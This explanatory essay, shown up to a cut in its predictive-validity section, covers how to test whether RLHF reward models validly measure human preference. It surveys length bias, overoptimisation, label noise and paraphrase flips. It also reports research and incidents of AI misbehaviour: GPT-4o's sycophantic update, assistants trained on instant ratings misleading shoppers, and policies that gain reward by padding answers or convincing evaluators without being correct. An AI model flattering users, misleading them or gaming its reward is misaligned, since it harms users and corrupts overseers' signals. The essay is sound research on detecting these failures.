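# Testing whether a reward model is a valid proxy for human preferences: predicting the results of training and resisting length bias

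## What a reward model measures and what would make the measure valid

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for the answer. Developers of large language models use the score as a stand-in for human preference because people cannot rate every answer that a model writes during training. The language model that developers train or steer with the scores is called the policy, and the reference policy is that same model before the training. The full procedure, from human comparisons to a retrained policy, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

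Automatic scores for text are older than RLHF. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, recounts that researchers in the 2010s trained translation and summarisation systems on measures of word overlap with a reference text, and the systems learned to write non-fluent text that scored well. Researchers introduced RLHF for games and robotics in 2017, proposed dedicated reward models in 2018 and applied them to summarisation in 2020. Gehrmann's main complaint is that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job, yet the people who build them rarely read each other's work. Citations across the two fields make up fewer than 10% of the total. This matters for validation because a reward model is a measuring instrument, and there is a long literature on how to test those.

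### Training on pairs of answers

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out the usual recipe. Annotators, or sometimes another model, compare two answers to the same prompt and mark one as chosen and the other as rejected. The reward model r gives each answer a number. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns the two numbers into a probability that the first answer wins:

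P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

If a reward model gives two answers scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the exponentials of those scores are 7.39 and 2.72. Dividing 7.39 by the sum of the two gives 0.73, so the scores imply a 73% chance that an annotator prefers the first answer. A gap of 2.0 between the scores would imply an 88% chance, and a gap of 0.1 would imply 52.5%.

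Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability it assigns to the annotators' choices. The loss for each pair is log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)). If two answers score 2.0 and 1.0, the loss is 0.31 when the annotator chose the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 when the annotator chose the other. In the second case, the update pushes the two scores towards each other.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so scores of 12.0 and 11.0 give the same loss as 2.0 and 1.0. The loss does not make scores comparable across prompts, so any study of what drives the score has to compare answers to the same prompt. Each label also records which answer won but not why. If annotators pick the longer answer more often than not, for good reasons or bad, a reward model that adds something for length will fit their choices better than one that does not.

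### What developers do with the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The developer draws N answers to a prompt from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The policy already writes each of these answers fairly often, which limits how far a flaw in the score can distort the result.

Reinforcement learning changes the weights. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the reference policy. The quantity to maximise is then the average, over prompts x and the policy's own answers y, of

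r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where π is the policy, π_ref the reference policy and β the price of drifting. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, hence the name KL penalty. Malik and colleagues trained with β = 0.05. At that price, an answer that has become 22,000 times as probable as it was under the reference policy loses about 0.5 points, so a score of 2.0 counts as 1.5.

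The penalty does little to limit a consistent bias. The policy that exactly maximises this objective multiplies the reference policy's odds between two answers by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the gap in their scores. Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 points to an answer just because it is longer. In a test on answer pairs, this is a 52.5% preference for the longer answer, which hardly anyone would notice. With β = 0.05, it multiplies the odds in favour of the longer answer by exp(2), or about 7.4. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, but they move towards it.

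Much of this training uses one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) compares the reward with a second network's prediction and limits the size of each update. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the second network. It draws a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and, in its original form, divides by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 2.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.0 become +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and so do scores of 1.02, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.98. So when a policy's answers to a prompt are about equally good, a slight length bias in the reward model can affect training as much as a real difference in quality would.

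Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no reward model while it runs. It trains on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the dispreferred one, with both measured against the reference policy. A developer can still use a reward model to label the pairs, by drawing several answers and marking the highest-scoring as preferred and the lowest-scoring as dispreferred. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) did this for image inpainting (filling in missing parts of a picture), then used the reward models again to evaluate the results. It required, at minimum, that a reward model give high scores to a system trained on that model's labels. Some reward models did not, and the researchers left them out of the later analyses.

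The reward models described so far are scalar, meaning that each is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. A generative reward model writes a verdict, often after some reasoning, and the developer reads the score from the text. A rubric-based one scores an answer against a list of separate criteria and combines the results. These designs make it easier to see what went into a score, but the score still needs to be tested. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) trained a policy on mathematics problems with a rubric-based judge as the reward, and the policy's answers became much shorter around the point where its training performance peaked, so length can distort a reward toward short answers as well as long ones. Adding a length penalty that acted only below a threshold of 200 steadied the run and improved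 the best validation accuracy by 4.7%.

### Construct validity and its sources

All of these uses assume that the score measures human preference, which nobody can observe directly in an answer. Psychologists faced the same problem with tests of intelligence and personality. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) called the unobservable attribute a test is meant to measure a construct, and asked what evidence could justify treating the score as a measure of it.

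Cronbach and Meehl's main example is an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is sufficient if the only aim is to predict sweating. Claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because X might equally measure academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl suppose that X also correlates 0.45 with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. The high correlations support the anxiety interpretation, and the negligible ones make it fairly safe to reject the ambition interpretation.

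The same article defines predictive validity as how well test scores predict an independent outcome obtained later, called the criterion. For a reward model, the scores come from answers that exist before training, and the natural criterion is the quality of the policy after training.

Another of its examples, a school that coaches pupils for an intelligence test, applies even more closely to reward models. The test is a valid measure of intellectual functioning if the coaching improves the pupils' schoolwork along with their scores, and a poor one if only the scores go up. Reinforcement learning resembles this coaching, because it trains a policy at length to score well on one reward model. A reward model can agree well with human choices on ordinary answers and still fail once thousands of updates have trained a policy towards whatever scores well. In this failure, called overoptimisation,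 the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) made explicit that a valid test needs low correlations as well as high ones. It should agree with independent measures of the same thing (convergent validity) and should not correlate too highly with measures of different things (discriminant validity). The paper reprints a 1934 study of schoolchildren in which classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings mostly reflected the method, perhaps a general liking for the child, and very little of the trait.

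Agreement between two reward models is weak convergent evidence if both learned from the same annotators' choices, because they will agree partly by sharing those annotators' habits. Fresh human choices are a better standard. *DualEval* (2026) checked two reward models against human verdicts on the kind of prompts they were meant to be used for. It measured pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. The proprietary model reached 0.74 on coding and 0.88 on mathematics, while the public one reached 0.57 and 0.71. With 195 coding pairs, the 95% interval around 0.57 runs from about 0.50 to 0.64, so the public model was barely distinguishable from chance on coding.

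Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains why benchmarks need discriminant evidence. Two mathematics benchmarks should correlate more with each other than with a history quiz, or else they give no grounds for speaking of mathematical ability in particular. Kearns found that the general "capabilities" researchers extracted from tables of benchmark results were often proxies for model size. Reward scores could likewise reflect response length, which is easy to measure, instead of the construct they are meant to measure.

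### Validity belongs to a use of the score

Whether a reward model is valid depends on what people infer from its scores, so the question has no single yes-or-no answer. As Cronbach and Meehl wrote of psychological tests, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Samuel Messick developed this point in a 1989 handbook chapter and restated it in 1995. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* defines validity as a judgement about how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on a score. Validity can change with the setting and with who or what produced the responses.

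Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's benchmark score can predict results well in best-of-16 sampling but poorly in PPO. Evidence that a reward model is valid for choosing among 16 answers is therefore not enough to show that it is valid for training.

Messick also named the two ways a score can go wrong. In construct underrepresentation, the measure leaves out part of the construct, as when a reward model judges tone well but factual accuracy badly. In construct-irrelevant variance, something outside the construct affects the score. One form, which Messick called construct-irrelevant easiness, occurs when incidental features let some people score higher than they deserve. A policy that gains reward by padding its answers is a close parallel.

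Borsboom and colleagues (2004) propose a stricter condition, that a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the thing being measured and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. Lin (2027) applies their argument to psychological tests on language models in *From Prompts to Constructs*. One can test the causal requirement by editing answers, since correcting a factual error should raise the score and padding should not. Whether the attribute exists is harder to test. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that RLHF relies on the assumptions that each annotator has a preference between the answers, that the comparison task captures it, and that pooling the annotators recovers a true signal when they disagree. They find these assumptions plausible when one answer is clearly better, but doubt them for value-laden questions,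 where some labels may be noise that reflects no preference.

The table below lists checks on a reward model based on these kinds of evidence. The audit distribution is the fixed set of prompts and answers on which the tester examines the reward model. The policy-induced distribution is the set of answers that a policy gives after being optimised against the reward model.

| Kind of evidence | Question about the reward model | Check | Result that counts against it |
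|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the construct | Does the audit distribution contain the kinds of prompt that the policy will meet? | Compare the audit prompts with a sample from the intended use, domain by domain | Whole domains or answer types are missing |
| Convergent | Does the score agree with independent measures of preference? | Pairwise accuracy on fresh choices by people who did not label the training data | Accuracy near 50%, or agreement only with reward models trained on the same labels |
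| Discriminant: length | Does the score rise with length when quality does not? | Correlation of score with length among answers to the same prompt; pairs of equal quality and unequal length | The longer answer wins when people see no difference |
| Discriminant: other features | Do flattery, agreement with the user or repetition raise the score? | Add the feature to an answer, leave the content alone, and score it again | The score goes up |
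| Predictive | Do scores from before training forecast the quality of the policy afterwards? | Train policies on several reward models and compare the forecasts with human ratings of the policies | The reward models with the best forecasts do not produce the best policies |
| Response to coaching | Does quality keep rising as training drives up the score? | Rate answers from successive stages of training, on the policy-induced distribution | The score climbs while the ratings stall or fall |

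### Why forecasting and independence from length need each other

A reward model can predict the results of training for the wrong reason, so predictive evidence is not enough on its own, even though it seems to matter most because developers care about the policy they end up with. Suppose that quality Q and length L vary independently across policies, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that the evaluators whose ratings serve as the criterion partly mistake length for quality, so that their rating is 0.6Q + 0.8L. A reward model that only counts words will correlate 0.8 with the ratings, while one that measures quality perfectly will correlate 0.6. A tester who relied on prediction alone would therefore choose the word counter. Among policies of equal length, however, the word counter cannot predict any differences in the ratings, while the quality measure predicts them perfectly.

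*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF brought to a chat model. The evaluation was also susceptible to length bias. When Dubois and colleagues adjusted AlpacaEval, a popular automatic evaluation, for length in 2024, its agreement with the LMSYS Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

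Later work is more encouraging about what reward models contribute. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a policy trained with a reward model on chat prompts averaged 729 tokens per answer on AlpacaEval, up from 668 for the base model, while one trained with a reward model on mathematics prompts dropped to 400. The AlpacaEval score controlled for length, so length alone did not account for the gains in quality. The 2024 result therefore does not show that every reward model measures only length, though it does show that a forecast must account for length to distinguish reward models that do from those that measure something more.

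Independence from length is also not enough. A reward model that assigned scores at random would have no correlation with length and would be useless. A more realistic danger is overcorrection. If a user asks for installation instructions that take twelve steps, an answer with all twelve is longer and better than one with five. Cronbach and Meehl showed how to estimate irrelevant variance in a test. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, a correlation of 0.40 between a creativity test and an arithmetic test means that at least 16% of the reliable variance, the square of 0.40, has nothing to do with creativity. We can't assume that the quality of an answer is independent of its length, so the same calculation for a reward model would mix legitimate and illegitimate variance. The requirement has to be that length does not raise the score when quality is equal. A correction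 that removes all correlation with length will discard information about quality, which should make the reward model's predictions of training results worse.

A reward model can also pass the length check before reinforcement learning and fail it later. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) compared reward models with a "gold" reward that served as the ground truth, and estimated the slope of each against the logarithm of answer length. On answers generated before reinforcement learning, the slopes were almost the same, differing by only 0.004 for one reward model. A correction fitted to those answers changes almost nothing and misses the length effect that appears during training. The length check therefore has to cover the policy-induced distribution as well, which requires training at least one policy, as the predictive check does.

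Both checks depend on a judgement of quality from outside the reward model. The forecast check uses it as the criterion for whether the forecast was right, and the length check uses it to establish that two answers are equally good. If that judgement itself favours long answers, a biased reward model can pass both checks.

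## Choosing the human judgement that the score should predict

Before running any of these checks, the tester has to choose which human judgement the score should predict. Suppose a user asks a shopping assistant for a television with 8K resolution. The user may give the chat a thumbs-up as soon as it ends. An expert who reads it alongside the product sheets may give it a lower rating, and a program could check the assistant's claims against those sheets. A week later, the user may return the television. These judgements can differ for the same answer, so a reward model that predicts one well may predict another badly.

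| Criterion | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Instant vote by a user or annotator | How the answer strikes a reader; cheap enough to collect in bulk | Errors the reader cannot see and anything that happens afterwards; the vote also mixes quality with annotators' taste for length and agreement |
| Expert's considered judgement | Mistakes and omissions that a layperson would overlook | How ordinary users take the answer; experts are slow, scarce and sometimes unable to say what bothers them |
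| Verified correctness | Facts, working code and obeyed instructions, with the same verdict every time | Tone, clarity and any question without a checkable answer |
| Later behaviour or hindsight | Whether the advice worked and whether the user regrets following it | Which answer caused the outcome; results arrive late and depend on much besides the answer |

Verified correctness often cannot separate one answer from another, even though it looks like the safest choice. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) collected six answers to each of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check. All six answers passed on 218 prompts and all six failed on 54, so the check could not distinguish between the answers to about half of the prompts.

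The choice of judge also matters, and for personalised answers the user's own judgement has no obvious substitute. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the personalised answer in 38.7% of comparisons and the unpersonalised one in 41.9%. Automatic judges, which had the same personal details, picked the personalised answer substantially more often than the users did.

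### When approval and outcomes diverge

The value of advice depends on what happens after the user acts on it. A user who rates the advice immediately has to guess the outcome, and that guess depends partly on what the assistant has just told them. Training on such ratings therefore rewards the assistant for raising the user's expectations, whether or not those expectations are accurate. If the user learns the outcome before rating, the assistant gains much less by exaggerating.

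Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this in an imaginary shop by training two versions of a shopping assistant with DPO. A larger language model played the customer and judged the chats. For one version, it judged each chat as soon as it ended. For the other, it judged after a simulated purchase had revealed whether the product met the customer's requirement. Then 200 people each used one of the two assistants and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, first immediately after deciding whether to buy, and again after the buyers had learned whether the product was suitable.

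The assistant trained on instant judgements and the one trained on hindsight received almost identical immediate ratings, 3.74 and 3.69. Their second ratings were 2.65 and 3.71, and their regret rates were 64% and 23%. Liang and colleagues also computed a utility for each decision: 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something unsuitable, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. The average utility was −0.16 for the first assistant and 0.43 for the second. A reward model that predicted the immediate ratings perfectly would have scored the two assistants about equally.

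The purchases were hypothetical, and the assistant could see every product feature while the customer could see none. This gave the assistant more opportunity than usual to mislead, so the gap is probably wider than it would be where users can check what they read.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

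Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations had looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and later called that the wrong decision. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The case is weaker evidence against thumbs-up votes than it may appear. In OpenAI's early assessment, several changes, including new uses of memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The experts' objections were also mostly about tone and style, and would have been hard to turn into a criterion. The more valuable lesson is that a policy trained to win thumbs-up votes should do well in a user trial that counts them, whether or not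 it has become more useful. OpenAI counts these votes among the measures in such trials, and the update had added them to the training reward.

Researchers disagree about whether ordinary RLHF, with annotators in place of users, also teaches policies to mislead. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (ICLR 2025) reported that, on reading comprehension and programming tasks, training made a policy better at convincing human evaluators that its answers were correct but did not make more of them correct. Other researchers then inspected the code for the reading task and found that it never gave the reward model the story that the questions were about, and that for nearly nine questions in ten it gave the policy too little of the story to answer.

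These critics re-ran one version of the experiment with a newer language model and gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose above 70%, and the reward no longer climbed while accuracy fell. The original team replied that the limited information was part of the design. The critics did not repeat the human study or re-run the programming task, and the newer model and some smaller fixes had been enough on their own to remove the divergence, although the policy then learned little. The critics accept that optimising for users' approval has misled users in real products, but their result undercuts the claim that a standard pipeline produces the effect by itself. It also gives the tester a reason to check, before using annotators' votes as the criterion, whether the annotators could see what they needed to tell a right answer from a wrong one, because otherwise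 they can reward only how convincing an answer sounds.

Later behaviour is a better guide to whether advice worked, but repeat use, the easiest kind to collect, is among the hardest to interpret. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) warns against treating endorsement, more frequent use and users' outcomes as interchangeable. It cites a four-week chatbot study by Fang and colleagues in which people who chose to use the chatbot more tended to have worse outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, but a tester who counted it as success would have rewarded behaviour associated with them. Exposure can also confound ratings collected after weeks of use. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that how useful people thought an AI system was depended more on sustained exposure than on whether the system was personalised.

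Random assignment helps with both problems. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI, and followed them for three weeks. A three-week study is too slow for testing every reward model. It would take less work to collect votes in bulk and follow up a small random sample, to check whether the votes agree with what happened next. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) lists whether preferences gathered in a study predict real use and outcomes as a question for future work.

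### Whether a label records a preference

In an ICML 2026 position paper, Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that annotators always have a preference to report. They argue that researchers should test for one before discussing how to combine votes. If labels have no preference behind them, averaging them or fitting a separate reward model to each annotator just models the noise more carefully.

The argument draws on sixty years of survey research. People answer questions they have no opinion about, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. People also construct preferences on the spot, which is why someone may choose A over B but rate B higher when scoring each on a scale. And they interpret the same question differently, so "helpful"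 may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose practical tests for the first two problems. The tester gives an annotator the same comparisons again after a delay and computes the share on which the choice stays the same. Guessing between two answers would produce a share near 0.5. For ratings on a 100-point scale, the tester can count two ratings as the same if they are within 15 points of each other. Rewording the question without changing its meaning shows whether the preference depends on the phrasing, and swapping the order of the two answers shows whether it depends on position. These tests don't detect annotators who interpret "helpful" differently from one another, because each annotator may be consistent. To detect those differences, the tester has to compare groups of annotators or interview them about how they understood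 the instructions.

The team looked for such inconsistencies in two public datasets of human ratings. In PRISM, annotators gave scores at least 15 points apart in 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical items. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which both the prompt and the reply were identical, and attributed 25 of them (57%) to the annotator having no real preference. They had selected those cases for being inconsistent, however, so this percentage can't be used to estimate how common such labels are overall. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 16.7% of ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points.

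The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, and removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some of this may come from the scale, since an annotator who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

The paper answers several objections. Averaging over many annotators reduces random errors but not errors that depend on how a question is worded. A richer statistical model could give each annotator and item its own error rate, but it would still treat missing preferences and wording-dependent ones as the same kind of noise, though they need different remedies. Carelessness alone does not explain the inconsistency, which persisted among annotators who passed attention checks. If full testing is too expensive, repeating a small subset of items still helps. The paper leaves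 open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model. Until someone shows that it does, repeat tests are better used to measure the noise in a criterion than to decide whose votes to discard.

Economists face a similar problem when they value goods that nobody sells, such as cleaner rivers. In stated-preference surveys, they ask households what they would pay, with no market price to check the answers against. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, describe how economists judge these answers. Support for a policy should fall as its cost rises. In a scope test, respondents should value a larger improvement at least as much as a smaller one that it contains. Economists also ask whether the question format rewards truthful answers, whether respondents believe that the survey matters, and whether stated values match real payments. The last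 check corresponds to comparing votes with later behaviour.

Alexander and Kling applied the tests to six language models by asking them to advise a household on a water-quality policy. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a yes vote in all 600 first-round trials at a household income of $75,000, even when the policy cost $3,000 a year. When it was asked instead for the highest acceptable tax for a household earning $100,000, its median answers were between $575 and $1,650. The two newest models passed every test of this kind that the researchers could score, but their estimates of the policy's value were about four and six times as high as people's, so a model's answers can be consistent and still be wrong.

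The same tests would work on annotators, since economists designed them for people. For a scope test, the tester could delete a necessary step from a set of instructions and check that annotators prefer the complete version. The question about incentives also applies, because a platform that pays annotators more for agreeing with the majority rewards them for guessing what others will choose.

### How label noise caps the result

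Even when annotators do have preferences, their labels contain errors, and these limit how well any reward model can score. Let q be the probability that a label matches the annotator's real preference, and a the probability that the reward model picks the answer the annotator really prefers. If the two make errors independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a·q + (1 − a)(1 − q)

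If q is 0.8, a perfect reward model scores 80%. One that is right 90% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. The real gap of ten points between them has shrunk to six, so the tester needs many more answer pairs to detect it. Rearranging the formula recovers the real accuracy:

a = (measured accuracy + q − 1) / (2q − 1)

Asking annotators the same question twice gives an estimate of q. If an annotator's errors on the two occasions are independent, the two choices will match with probability q² + (1 − q)². In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of them, which gives a q of 0.80. The match rate was 73.9% (q = 0.85) where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% (q = 0.71) where they had called it slightly better. With only 75 comparisons, the 95% interval around 68.0% runs from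 about 57% to 79%, which corresponds to a q between 0.69 and 0.88.

The study tested its reward model only on the strong preferences, where the model reached 72.8% accuracy. If q is 0.85, its real accuracy is about 83%. The same correction raises the accuracy of a language model acting as judge from 59.6% to about 64%.

These corrections depend on independent errors, and a reward model trained on similar annotators' choices will share some of their errors. Suppose the labels are wrong on 20 pairs out of 100, and a reward model is wrong on ten pairs, all among those 20. It agrees with the labels on 90 pairs, while a perfect reward model agrees on 80. A reward model that reproduced every one of the annotators' errors would score 100%. Asking annotators the same question twice does not reveal shared errors, because an annotator who favours long answers will favour them both times. So when a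 reward model scores above the cap, the tester should suspect shared errors before concluding that the labels were better than expected. A second criterion with different weaknesses, such as verified correctness, can help to decide between these explanations.

Noise weakens correlations as well. The psychologist Charles Spearman published the attenuation formula in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the scores × reliability of the ratings)

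Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that is not random error. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski put it at 0.73 for the average of three human ratings in HelpSteer2, a public dataset of answers rated for helpfulness. For a single rater, they give figures from 0.48 to 0.78, depending on the method. The highest figure is probably too high, since it is based only on the three raters who agreed most. The reward models' scores had reliabilities of 0.95 to 0.99 when the researchers reworded the prompts.

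With an assumed reliability of 0.97, the reward model's scores would correlate only 0.84 with the three-person average, and only 0.68 with a single rater whose reliability was 0.48, even if they tracked real helpfulness perfectly. An observed correlation of 0.50 would therefore imply a true correlation of 0.59 if measured against the three-person average and 0.73 if measured against the single rater. Averaging ten such raters would raise the reliability of the ratings to 0.90 and the maximum correlation to 0.94. As with pairwise accuracy, the correction assumes independent errors, so it will overstate validity if the reward model has the same biases as the raters.

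### How often rewording flips the reward model's choice

The reliabilities of 0.95 and above come from rewording only the prompts, not the answers, so they are limited evidence that reward models are far steadier than people. Even when scores are reliable overall, a small shift can reverse the choice between two answers with close scores.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) had a language model paraphrase the prompts and both answers in RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with known winners. The accuracy of a conventionally trained reward model fell by 5.0 percentage points on ordinary chat, 4.9 on reasoning, 6.6 on difficult chat and 11.8 on safety. These are net losses, so the share of choices that flipped is at least as large, and probably larger because some pairs will have gone from wrong to right.

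*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) searched for worst-case rewordings that reverse a reward model's choice between two answers. It finds the words in each answer that most affect the model's preference, asks GPT-4o to rephrase them without changing the meaning, and repeats this until the choice flips, up to 15 times. On a harmlessness dataset, this reversed 41.0% of one leading reward model's initially correct choices and 37.8% of another's. Some of the rewordings made more than superficial changes. In one published example, a measured reply to someone who drinks to relax became one that opened with "Wow", and a human reader might also have rated it lower. The worst case is still relevant to training because reinforcement learning also searches for wordings that score well.

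A tester can measure the flip rate directly by rewording each pair several times. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) does this for reward models that judge robots. It measures how often a paraphrase changes the verdict given under the original wording. It separately measures the share of cases in which at least one paraphrase leads to a verdict of success and another to a verdict of failure. That share can only grow as the tester adds paraphrases, so it means little unless the tester reports how many there were.

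The flip rate also sets an upper limit on the reward model's accuracy, which can be calculated without new human labels. If a rewording doesn't change which response people prefer but does change which one the reward model scores higher, the model must be wrong on one of the two wordings. If this happens on 20% of pairs, the model's accuracy averaged over the two wordings cannot exceed 90%.

Training can make a reward model's choices more consistent under paraphrase. Wu and colleagues added a penalty for giving an answer and its paraphrase different scores. The loss of accuracy under paraphrase fell from 5.0 to 1.4 points on ordinary chat and from 11.8 to 3.9 on safety, but it barely changed on difficult chat and rose slightly on reasoning. Accuracy on the original chat pairs also dropped, from 93.6% to 90.5%. The more consistent reward model still led to better results in best-of-64 sampling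 and in training on the answers selected that way. Its answers won up to 59% of comparisons with those from the conventional model, but a language model judged them, so the gain has not yet been tested against human judgement.

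## Testing whether scores predict the quality of the trained model

Once the tester has chosen a criterion, the predictive check can begin. It has five steps:

1. Collect several reward models.
2. Score each of them offline, on the audit distribution.
3. Optimise the same starting policy against each reward model, with the same prompts and settings.
4. Measure the resulting policies on the criterion.
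5. Correlate the offline scores with those measurements.

Each reward model adds one point to the correlation, no matter how many answers the tester scores with it, and step 3 uses most of the compute. The training runs in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) took about 2,950 GPU-hours, even though the reward models had only 1.7 billion parameters. Training the reward models and sampling and scoring answers took under 100 GPU-hours. A reliable forecast would therefore save a lot of money, but few teams can afford enough training runs to test whether a forecast is reliable.

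Step 3 only works if the runs differ only in their reward model. *EnGRICH* (2026) is a good example. Its four runs use the same prompts, starting policy, optimisation settings and generation budget. The reward models stay frozen during training, and the judges of the final policies are independent of those reward models.

The tester has more choice in the other steps. In step 2, the tester can compute pairwise accuracy, check whether the reward model ranks whole language models correctly, or count how often it picks a correct answer from many candidates. In step 3, the tester can use best-of-N sampling, which takes little compute, or full training, which is closer to what developers do. In step 5, the tester can use the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, or the Spearman correlation, which compares only their order.

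### Pairwise accuracy and users' votes

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known version of this check with human votes. They built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), and tested which of its metrics predicted the results of training. One part of PPE has 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous language models. The other part has 2,555 prompts whose answers a program can check, with 32 answers to each prompt from a single language model.

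Frick and colleagues chose nine popular reward models with high scores on the original RewardBench. The starting policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Frick and colleagues then used each reward model's scores to build a separate training set. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and the answer at a randomly drawn rank became the dispreferred one, with the same draw for every reward model. They trained a policy on each set with DPO and put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024. Together with three unmodified models, the policies collected 12,190 votes.

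The best policy had an Arena score of 1216, compared with 1172 for the worst and 1178 for the starting policy. On this scale, a 44-point gap means that users prefer the better policy's answer about 56% of the time. Four of the nine policies scored below the starting policy, though within the margin of error of about 10 points. A developer who chose the wrong reward model could therefore get no benefit from training.

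Pairwise accuracy on the human votes predicted these results best, with a Pearson correlation of 0.77. Metrics that compared the reward model's ranking of 20 language models with the users' ranking had almost no correlation with the results. A reward model can learn that one language model usually beats another and still misjudge many individual answers. In training, it has to distinguish between answers that all come from the same policy, so being able to rank language models helps little.

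Accuracy on the checkable prompts predicted the votes less well, but it was more robust to style. Mathematics was the most informative single subject. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for the style of the answers, the correlations with human-vote metrics fell slightly, while those with correctness metrics did not change. Pairwise accuracy was probably predicting users' taste in style in part. PPE also includes a baseline that scores answers only by length, but no policy was trained on it.

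A reward model's scores in its worst categories predicted the results of training better than its average score did. Frick and colleagues put the scores for each category of prompt, such as coding or hard prompts, on a common scale and compared different ways of combining them. Giving the lowest scores more weight raised accuracy's correlation with the results from 0.77 to as much as 0.80, and raised the correlation for nearly every other metric too. They suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one domain, even if the reward model is strong elsewhere. The explanation is plausible, but such a small increase is weak evidence with only nine policies, and the other metrics don't confirm it independently because they use the same nine.

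RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes. This is weaker evidence against RewardBench than it appears, because the researchers had picked reward models from the top of RewardBench, so the scores varied little and the remaining differences were mostly noise. A test of whether a benchmark can distinguish good reward models from bad ones needs to include both.

### Best-of-N is easier to predict than training

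In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced bad reward models by training ten from the same base, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model in turn served as the gold standard in place of human preference, with the other nine as imperfect proxies. This gave 90 pairings without new human votes. For each pairing, they compared the proxy's accuracy with the quality of the policy optimised against it.

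They measured that quality with the normalised drop ratio:

normalised drop ratio = (J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀))

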